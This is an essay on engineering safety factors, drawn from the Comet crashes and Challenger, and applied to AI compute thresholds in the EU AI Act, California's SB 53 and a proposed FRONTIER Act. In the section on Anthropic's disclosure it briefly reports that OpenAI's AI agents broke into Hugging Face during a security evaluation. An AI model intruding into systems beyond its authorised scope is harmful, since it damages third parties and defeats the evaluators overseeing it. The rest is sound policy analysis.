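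On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurized flights, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services while a committee looked for the cause. The committee thought fire was most likely. It also considered fatigue in the wings, but de Havilland's designers still thought that the 18,000 cycles removed any doubt about the cabin. The committee recommended many modifications without finding a cause, and the Comets returned to service on March 23. Sixteen days later a second Comet, which had made 900 flights, crashed near Naples.

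The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a complete Comet cabin in a tank of water and pumped water in and out of it to simulate the pressure changes of repeated flights. The aircraft had already made 1,230 flights, and its cabin split open from the corner of a window after another 1,830 simulated ones, or 3,060 in all. P. B. Walker, who led the laboratory's structures work, suggested that this might be equivalent to about 2,500 flights in service, because the test left out vibration and some other loads.

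Wreckage from Elba showed that the first Comet's cabin had failed in the same way, starting near a window in the roof for radio aerials. Investigators recovered very little of the second aircraft, so they could say only that the same explanation seemed to fit.

Walter Tye, the regulator's chief technical officer, was not fully convinced, because he thought it improbable that two Comet cabins would fail at around 1,000 flights if the average life was 3,000. Walker replied that the lives of nominally identical structures can differ by a factor of at least nine when the stress is high, and the lives of the three Comet cabins differed by a factor of little more than three. The court accepted fatigue as the cause of the Elba crash, partly because Tye could not suggest another.

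### Why the cabin section lasted longer

De Havilland's cabin section had lasted about six times as long as the complete aircraft. The court traced part of the difference to a strength test at 2P that the company had run earlier on the same section.

The stress in a cabin's skin is highest around openings such as windows. Using strain gauges, the laboratory estimated that it reached about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of a window under the working pressure. The alloy breaks at about 65,000. Doubling the pressure would raise the stress to 86,000 if all the metal stayed elastic, but a small area at the corner stretches permanently while most of the skin around it stays elastic. When the pressure drops, the surrounding skin springs back and squeezes the stretched area. When the cabin next returns to working pressure, the stress at the corner is much lower than before, and the metal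 there can survive many more cycles.

De Havilland had raised the pressure in its test section to 2P twice, and to between P and 2P nearly twenty more times. The pressure in the Comet in the tank had never gone above 1⅓P. Because the section had been through these strength tests before its fatigue test, it was a poor guide to the fatigue life of aircraft that had not.

The court called this a partial explanation. The section also had a stiff bulkhead close to its windows, where a real cabin continues, and nobody could say whether this made it stronger or weaker. The section may also have been an unusually durable example. R. H. T. Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the court that he had known the overload might lengthen the section's life. He had considered 18,000 cycles more than enough to make up for that, and the court thought this reasonable given what engineers knew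 at the time.

The company had also estimated the stress near the windows at 28,000 pounds per square inch, which implied that the metal could bear 2.3 times that stress before breaking. The laboratory's estimate for the edge of the window, including other flight loads, was 45,700, which implied a factor of 1.4. The court's technical advisers warned that comparing the two figures directly was misleading, since de Havilland's was an average over two or three inches of skin. But for fatigue, the peak stress matters more than the average, because cracks tend to start where stress is highest.

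### Challenger's O-rings

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings were meant to seal each joint, but on earlier flights hot gas had eroded some of the rings and sometimes leaked past them, which engineers called blow-by.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how officials interpreted the erosion on an earlier flight, 51-C. The erosion had reached one-third of the ring's radius. Engineers had found in an experiment that a ring failed only when they cut it one full radius deep, so officials concluded that there was "a safety factor of three".

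The arithmetic is the same as for a rope that breaks at three times its working load, but a rope is meant to carry a load, and the O-rings were not meant to erode. Feynman compares them to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. In his view, the bridge has no safety factor even though it has not collapsed, because the crack is already a failure of the design. By that definition, the O-rings had failed before Challenger's last flight, and the safety factor of 3 that officials believed they had did not exist.

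Even if some erosion had been acceptable, the calculation used the wrong figure. It used the damage from one flight, one-third of a radius, but a safety factor should be based on the worst damage that could reasonably occur. Nobody knew how bad that could be, because erosion varied between flights and between joints for reasons officials did not understand.

They did have a mathematical model, in which erosion rose with the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring. Feynman points out that the 0.58 came from fitting a line to data on a similar material, and that some data points were twice the predicted value and others half of it. This scatter alone could turn a predicted erosion of one-third of the radius into two-thirds, reducing the safety factor from 3 to 1.5. The strength of the gas jet was also unknown, because it depended on holes that formed in the joint's putty. Blow-by showed that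 a ring could fail to seal when it had barely eroded, so the depth of erosion did not fully measure the danger.

### Past survival and the pressure to fly

Officials often defended a risk by pointing out that the shuttle had flown with it before. Feynman compares this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger's last flight were weak evidence that the risk was low. Feynman reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99^24, or about 79%. If the managers were right, it was almost 100%. The safe flights therefore favored the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to 1. Even at 1 in 25, the failure rate of solid-fuel rockets up to that time, the chance of 24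 safe flights was 38%. Engineers could learn much more about the risk from the erosion than from the safe landings.

As officials accepted the same problems again and again, their standards slipped. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the "normalization of deviance". Feynman gives an example from the shuttle's main engines, which worked properly on Challenger's last flight. NASA originally let an engine run for a given time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing, which gave a safety factor of 2. NASA later applied the rule to separate components, including the turbine blades of a fuel pump.

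Inspectors then found cracks in some blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the new limit. To show that this was cautious, officials pointed to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, since half of that time, 1,900 seconds, was still above the limit. But two other turbines that had run for 3,800 seconds or more had 17 cracked blades between them. NASA had also cut the safety factor from 2 to 1 at best by setting the limit at the time when inspectors first saw cracks, and in later tests cracks appeared as early as 1,150 seconds. Finally, officials argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, not a cracked one, a definition under which no blade had ever failed.

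Feynman acknowledges that this last argument might have been correct if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights. But the evidence that they did was three engines that had run for a long time with a few cracked blades. Officials had applied the same reasoning to the O-rings, treating partial damage as a sign of remaining strength.

A stricter standard would have delayed flights. Feynman notes that it was important to keep the 1,375-second limit high because one of Challenger's engines would be very close to it by the end of the flight. He also complains that officials accepted known weaknesses without delaying a launch to deal with them. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, management did not recommend redesigning the joint or call for the shuttle to stay grounded until the problem was solved. Cost was already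 the selection board's main concern in 1973, when NASA chose Thiokol to build the boosters even though the board ranked it last of four companies for design, development and verification.

Feynman's evidence for the influence of the schedule is weaker than his evidence for the influence of past safe flights, but the two pressures reinforced each other. Delaying a launch had obvious drawbacks, and every safe flight made a delay seem less necessary.

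### Whether a larger factor would have helped

A larger safety factor might well have prevented the Quebec Bridge's collapse. The Royal Commission concluded that engineers of the time could have built a safe bridge with the same span, but only by using considerably more metal than they would have needed if they had understood steel columns better. A larger factor would have added that metal. Raising the factor by a tenth would also have offset the error in the bridge's weight, even at the higher end of Cooper's estimate. The main doubt is whether the larger factor would have been applied to the lattice as well as the ribs. Thicker ribs alone would have made the bridge heavier without strengthening the lattice much.

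For the Comet, the answer depends on whether the factor applied to pressure or to fatigue life. Testing the cabin at a higher pressure would not have revealed the problem, and might have made the fatigue test even more misleading. The company could instead have divided the fatigue test result by a safety factor and retired each aircraft at that age. The table shows the limits this would have given with a factor of 4, which the US Air Force long used for fatigue life, and with a factor of 9, the range that Walker described.

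| Test | Cycles before failure | Flights allowed with a factor of 4 | Flights allowed with a factor of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin section, overloaded first (1953) | 18,000 | 4,500 | 2,000 |
| Complete aircraft (1954) | 3,060 | 765 | 340 |

A better test would have done more to prevent the two Comet crashes than doubling the safety factor. The aircraft crashed after 1,290 and 900 flights. A factor of 4 applied to the test result for the complete aircraft would have retired both in time. Even a factor of 9 applied to the result for the overloaded section would have retired neither, and saving the second aircraft would have taken a factor of more than 20.

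The best case for a larger factor on the Comet concerns the cabin's design. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board suggested that riveted joints, window frames and similar parts might have to withstand 3P. Designing those parts for 3P instead of 2.5P would have lowered their stress by about a sixth, and metal lasts longer under lower stress. It is unclear whether that would have been enough, but De Havilland later planned to lower the stresses throughout the cabin, which amounts to using a larger factor.

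A larger safety factor could have saved Challenger only if NASA officials had enforced it. Under a required factor of 4 against erosion, erosion through one-third of a ring's radius would have broken the rule, and the shuttle would have stayed on the ground after flight 51-C until engineers fixed the joint. A strict number set in advance can force a halt that nobody wants to call. But officials came up with the factor of 3 only after they had seen the damage, and they had already weakened a factor of 2 for the turbine blades when it became inconvenient. They had also set aside the stricter rule implied by the design, that the rings should not erode at all.

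A larger safety factor works best against errors of limited size, such as a weight estimate that is 18% too low. For AI compute limits, algorithmic progress is the closest parallel to the bridge's growing weight. An AI test that does not represent real use is more like the Comet's cabin section, and the margin needed to make up for it could be very large. The O-ring mistake would be to see a model complete a third of the steps in a dangerous task and conclude that there is a safety factor of three.

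## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act contains the most concrete compute threshold now in force, set at 10^25 FLOP. According to *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, this number approximates the compute used for the most advanced models of the time, whose capabilities nobody yet understood well. The Air Corps arrived at its safety factor of 1.5 in a similar way, from the loads that pilots were already reaching. Because the EU's number doesn't come from an estimate of where harm begins, the threshold has no stated safety margin. Any margin it does have depends on how accurately developers can count their compute, and on how much capability they can add without increasing that count.

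### The presumption and how to rebut it

Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the capability level required will rise as the leading models improve. A model could therefore stop qualifying because its competitors improved, even if it remained just as dangerous. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

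A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies set aside chips for a large training run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking their compute for as long as they develop the model, because later training also counts toward the threshold.

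A provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It has to supply evidence, such as benchmark scores, and can use forecasts if the model is unfinished. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as a reason, because a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. While it waits for a decision, the provider must meet all its obligations, including reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from attackers.

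The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel. It appointed the panel's 60 experts in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

### Attempts to change the number

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed the Commission to raise the threshold and so reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision.

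In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital rules. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained to Euronews (2025) that the package missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold". The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But by April 2026 it had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

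The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed the 10^25 threshold as in force.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data:

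C ≈ 6 × P × N

Here P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and N is the number of tokens, the pieces of text it trains on. To process one token, the computer does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If the model trains on the same data several times, each pass counts toward N. One model in the Commission's examples trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its N is about 10 trillion.

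The other method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The first method gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just under the threshold. Suppose the developer trained it on 9,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so at full speed they would have performed 2.3 × 10^25. The second method's answer then depends on utilization:

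| Method | Assumption | Estimate (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and data | 6 operations per parameter per token | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Hardware | 30% utilization | 6.9 × 10^24 | No |
| Hardware | 39% utilization | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Hardware | 50% utilization | 1.15 × 10^25 | Yes |

Estimates of a training run's compute will roughly agree if the developer measures utilization, but an outsider who has to guess utilization could put the same run above or below the threshold.

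The gap can be much wider, as with the Commission's example "Model H", which has a billion parameters and took 370,000 hours of H100 time to train. Assuming 50% utilization, the Commission estimates its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The first method would give the same result only if the model had been trained on about 108 trillion tokens, and none of the Commission's other examples used more than 36 trillion. With 36 trillion, the first method gives 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the hardware estimate. With 12 trillion, which a larger model on the list used, it gives 7.2 × 10^22, or one-ninth. That last figure is below 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. Utilization may have been far below 50%, or the chips may have spent much of their time on work that the first method doesn't count.

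The first method suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so counting all of them overestimates the compute.

### What providers must count

Providers must generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the main training run, fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. They must count the compute for all the synthetic data they generate, including any they discard. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. If it builds a model from the parameters of older models, it must also count the compute that went into those models.

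Providers can leave out compute used for testing the finished model, failed experiments, and research that helps only by informing staff. They can also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, had recommended that the Commission take a similar approach and count all compute unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion.

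### The 30% tolerance

The Commission accepts any estimation method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. If a provider estimates 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, the true figure could be as high as 1.29 × 10^25 and still be within that tolerance. The provider would not have to notify anyone, as long as the estimate was honest and later training did not take the total over the threshold. To be sure of staying below 10^25 despite a 30% error, a provider would need an estimate of about 7.7 × 10^24 or less.

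The tolerance matters little if the safety margin is large. If a dangerous capability first appears at 10^27 FLOP, a 30% error reduces the margin from a factor of 100 to 77. But the Commission relies on what providers tell it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check reported compute or confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. A provider that wanted to stay under the threshold could choose the assumptions that give the lowest estimate it could defend. In the example above, the choice of utilization alone changes the estimate by more than 30%.

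### Models that another company modifies

A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it can't find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledged that few modifications were large enough to meet the limit in 2025.

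This rule may leave a gap just below 10^25. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another continues the training with 2.9 × 10^24, or 32% as much. The total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, but the first company never crossed the threshold and the second probably doesn't count as a provider. If the first company had done all the training, it would have had to notify the Commission. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant or designate the model, but it would have to know about the model first.

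### Distillation and compute at run time

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "parent" model. The student's compute count excludes the compute used to train the parent but includes the compute used to generate the training material, unless that material is publicly accessible.

For example, a parent model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A student model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes 3 × 10^24. If the parent generated one trillion of the student's tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that adds 10^24. The student's total is then 4 × 10^24, well under the threshold, although the student was trained on output from a model far above the threshold. If the parent generated all 10 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.3 × 10^25, which is over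 the threshold. The developer could apparently bring the total back down to 3 × 10^24 by publishing the generated tokens. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data, but that reason doesn't apply to a developer that generated the data itself.

The count also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions. *Beyond Training* suggests that a model that reasons at length might need only a hundredth of the training compute for the same capability. Erben and colleagues consider this one of several reasons why compute in the main training run has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. Other reasons include training on other models' outputs and frequent updates to models already in use.

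Adding this compute to the total would not solve the problem, because the total would then mostly measure how popular a model is. The 100-billion-parameter model above needs about 2 × 10^16 operations to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning, so it would take 500 million such answers to reach 10^25. The danger depends on how much compute a user can spend on one problem, which the developer may not know when it has to notify the Commission. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to comply with the Act, partly addresses this. Its signatories recognize that they should consider the compute available at run time when they assess a model's risks, but only for models that already count as posing systemic risk.

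### Whether the threshold is too low

The best-known complaint about the threshold comes from the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They thought 10^25 FLOP might have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the number, give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, consider thresholds based on capability, and enforce the rules only against risks specific to the most advanced models. By April 2026, Bertuzzi had reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

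Hundreds of models could come from fewer providers, since one company may release many models and reuse much of its safety work, but each additional model still adds to the regulator's workload. The chairs wanted the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, to have 100 people in its safety unit. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers were about to take effect. With 300 models above the threshold, each of those 36 people would have about eight to oversee, and the most dangerous models might get less attention than they need.

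*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. They think thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that tracking a fixed level of capability is harder because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling. Covering only the top models would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but a ranking has no safety margin in the engineering sense, because the top 20 models might all be harmless or the 21st might be dangerous.

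The effect of a higher threshold depends on D, the compute at which danger begins. If D is 10^27 FLOP, raising the threshold to 10^26 reduces the margin from 100-fold to 10-fold, which is probably still enough for a filter. If D is 5 × 10^25, dangerous models could fall below the new threshold, and the Commission would have to find and designate them one by one.

Defenders of the current threshold can reply that the Act already lets providers rebut the presumption. The provider of a 10^25 model should find this easier each year, as the leading models move further ahead. But the provider has to meet the full obligations until the Commission decides, and a small staff may take a long time to decide hundreds of cases. More staff and faster decisions would relieve much of the burden on providers of harmless models without reducing the safety margin. If the Commission can't provide them, the case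 for a higher threshold is much stronger.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker's objection is more basic, because it would apply to a threshold of any size. Cohere, whose research lab Hooker led, summarizes the argument in its primer. Compute is a poor guide to capability, because cleaner data, better fine-tuning and new designs can improve a model without more compute. Capability is also a poor guide to risk, which depends as well on the training data, how people use the model and what its developer has done to make it safe. Operations are hard to count consistently, and developers may try to stay under the threshold instead of making their models safer.

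The primer's main evidence is that small models often outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while one with 3.8 billion took only 7.5 × 10^22, because the smaller model trained on about 11 times as much data. A small model that beats a large one is therefore only partial evidence against a compute threshold. It is better evidence that newer methods get more out of the same compute, which is a serious problem for any fixed threshold.

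In 2024 the primer also said that probably no existing model met the thresholds then in force, so regulators might overlook present risks. A year later the chairs worried that too many models would cross the threshold. Both concerns support the primer's recommendation that the threshold change over time. The primer also recommended clearer rules for counting operations, which the Commission has since provided in its guidelines.

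Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gives the same reply as Heim and Koessler, that compute is only a first filter. It adds that without a compute threshold, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model, which many startups could not afford. Other criteria for choosing which models to test, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release. The article concedes that compute thresholds do little about present harms such as sexual deepfakes and racial bias. But it argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so a new danger should appear in them first.

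That argument is strongest for the first appearance of a dangerous capability. The threshold offers less protection later, when other developers can reproduce the capability in a model below it. Transformer leaves open whether thresholds should eventually rise, to cover only the leading models, or fall, as smaller models catch up. For models that rely less on training compute, it points to drafts of SB 1047, a Californian AI bill, which would also have covered models with capabilities similar to those above the threshold. The EU's power to designate models could cover these models too, but the Commission would have to find them before they caused harm.

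## The American threshold of 10^26 operations and falling compute needs

American lawmakers have mostly used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The number dates from October 2023 and has not changed since, although the compute needed for a given capability has fallen every year. In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

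### From an executive order to state laws

President Biden introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in an executive order on AI. The order required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than that, including how they secured it and how it did in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace both numbers with its own criteria and keep those up to date. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

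California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, kept the larger number. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a "frontier model" is one designed for general use and trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations. The law therefore excludes specialized biological models, which had the strictest threshold in the executive order. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds that the count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that rewards good answers) and other material changes to the model. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

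An earlier draft was stricter, with a revenue test of $100 million. Legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology will instead send the legislature recommended changes. The first are due by January 1, 2027, and more are due every year after that, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

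The department must keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Like the EU's threshold, the definition is meant to follow the leading models rather than leave a margin below dangerous ones. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes, according to the text on CounselStack.

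New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models whose computing cost more than $100 million. It also applied to models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, so it would have covered some distilled models that the EU's rules don't cover. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including a $500 million revenue test. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

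### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill with the same threshold. It went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers of models above 10^26 into three tiers by how much they earned and spent over the previous three years:

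| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Let a licensed outside organization assess its safety measures continuously |

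The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under the bill, so the Secretary could not use this power against it even if it posed such a risk. States would have little room to regulate such models themselves. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill is meant to override.

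A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years, but could only raise it. This conflicts with the bill's criteria, which require the Under Secretary to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to consider advances in algorithms. Such advances are a reason to lower the threshold. If the right threshold fell to 10^25, only Congress could lower it from 10^26.

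The one-way power makes more sense as a response to what worried people in 2025. Orrick warned that cheaper computing and rising investment would push more and more models over a fixed threshold, which would then cover developers that legislators never meant to regulate. Dangerous models can fall below the same threshold during the same period, because algorithms improve along with chips.

### Anthropic's disclosure

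Outsiders could not tell how serious the second problem was, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan and another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, in many cases much less. They added that some of these models had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

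Kaplan says algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability, and he expects this to continue as AI makes researchers more productive. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. Such a developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments and generating training data. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" in AI research, but a threshold for a single training run misses most of that use.

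The word "most" is consistent with the largest models being over the threshold, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Nesov thinks Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong page, includes a guess that Mythos is among the first models big enough to make good use of 10^27 operations. These are guesses by outsiders, whose record is mixed. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 operations, then cut the estimate to about a quarter of that after the disclosure.

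If Mythos and Fable took more than 10^26 operations to train, the American threshold still covers the strongest models, but perhaps not for long. Nesov supposes that the first Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then are three times as efficient. Anthropic could then train an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, right at the threshold.

The disclosure covers reinforcement learning as well as the main training run, so leaving out compute used later in training doesn't explain the low numbers. The figures would be easier to compare with the EU's if Anthropic said whether they include compute used to generate synthetic data, which the Commission counts.

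In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left this incident outside the scope of regulation. Outsiders can't easily check this claim without OpenAI's compute figures. If McCandlish is right, the threshold's safety margin was already below 1 for at least one kind of harm.

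### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute old and new methods need to reach the same level of performance. If last year's methods needed 10^26 FLOP and this year's need 2 × 10^25, efficiency has improved fivefold.

Anson Ho and colleagues analyzed over 200 results from language models between 2012 and 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score at predicting text halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 3, each year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of about 5.3 to 1.8.

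*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) combined the results of many tests into a single scale of capability, and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 per year. By August 2026 people were citing a range that went as high as a factor of 60 per year, which would halve the compute needed every two months.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a study based on text prediction misses that gain. Researchers must also decide whether to count better training data as algorithmic progress. For a compute threshold they should, because better data, like a better algorithm, lowers the compute needed to reach a dangerous capability.

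Errors in outside estimates of compute also distort estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose researchers compare two models released two years apart and estimate a 36-fold efficiency gain, or 6-fold per year. If the newer model used only a quarter of the compute they assumed, the gain was 144-fold, or 12-fold per year. Public estimates of Claude's compute were typically too high, so some published rates of algorithmic progress may be too low. But if researchers also overestimated the older model's compute by the same factor, the errors would cancel.

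*My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60% or 80% of all AI progress. If training compute tripled in a year, a sixfold gain in efficiency would make the algorithmic share ln 6 / (ln 6 + ln 3), or 62%, and a sixtyfold gain would make it 79%. Both fit the range, so this rough check does little to narrow down the rate of efficiency gains.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

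Some new methods help large models much more than small ones, which gain little. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token might be 1.1 times as efficient as the older design at 10^20 FLOP, but four times as efficient at 10^25.

Davidson guesses that AI companies calculate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match their newest model. In his example, a company uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP where the old methods would have needed 10^26, a gain of about 3. But the company also tripled its compute that year, which made the new methods look better. At last year's scale of 10^25 FLOP, the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the new ones, a gain of 2.5. Davidson suspects that rumors of tenfold yearly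 gains come from the first kind of calculation.

A rate of efficiency gain measured in frontier-scale training runs is probably accurate enough for a threshold near the frontier, since companies will use the new methods at about that scale. But it may exaggerate how fast small training runs become dangerous. A regulator who saw a fourfold gain at 10^25 operations could not assume the same gain at 10^23. Small experiments can instead understate gains, because a method that saves 10% of the compute in a test run may save far more in a full-sized one. A regulator therefore needs to know the scale at which a rate was measured before using it to set a limit.

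### How long a margin lasts

Let M be today's margin, D/T, the compute at which danger begins divided by the threshold. If methods become g times as efficient each year, D falls to D/g after one year and to D/g^t after t years. The margin is gone when D reaches T, which happens when g^t equals M. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln(M) / ln(g)

| Starting margin | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 60 times a year |
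|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 20 months |

Each extra order of magnitude adds the same amount of time, so lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations gives regulators about two more years at the slowest of these rates and seven more months at the fastest, whatever D is.

By the same formula, the margin of the 10^26 threshold would have shrunk in the little more than three years since October 2023, by a factor of about 30 if methods improved threefold a year or about 260 if they improved sixfold. To restore the original margin, legislators would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 or 4 × 10^23, respectively. This does not prove that 10^26 is now too high, because nobody knows what the original margin was. But anyone who thought that threshold was about right in 2023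 should find it hard to defend today.

Solving the formula for the margin needed between revisions gives g^t. Under the FRONTIER Act, up to two years could pass between reviews, and a new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Even if the Under Secretary could lower the number, the margin would have to last about two and a half years. It would need to be a factor of 16 at a threefold yearly gain and 88 at a sixfold one, before allowing for any other uncertainty. California's yearly review requires a smaller margin, provided that the legislature acts promptly on the department's advice.

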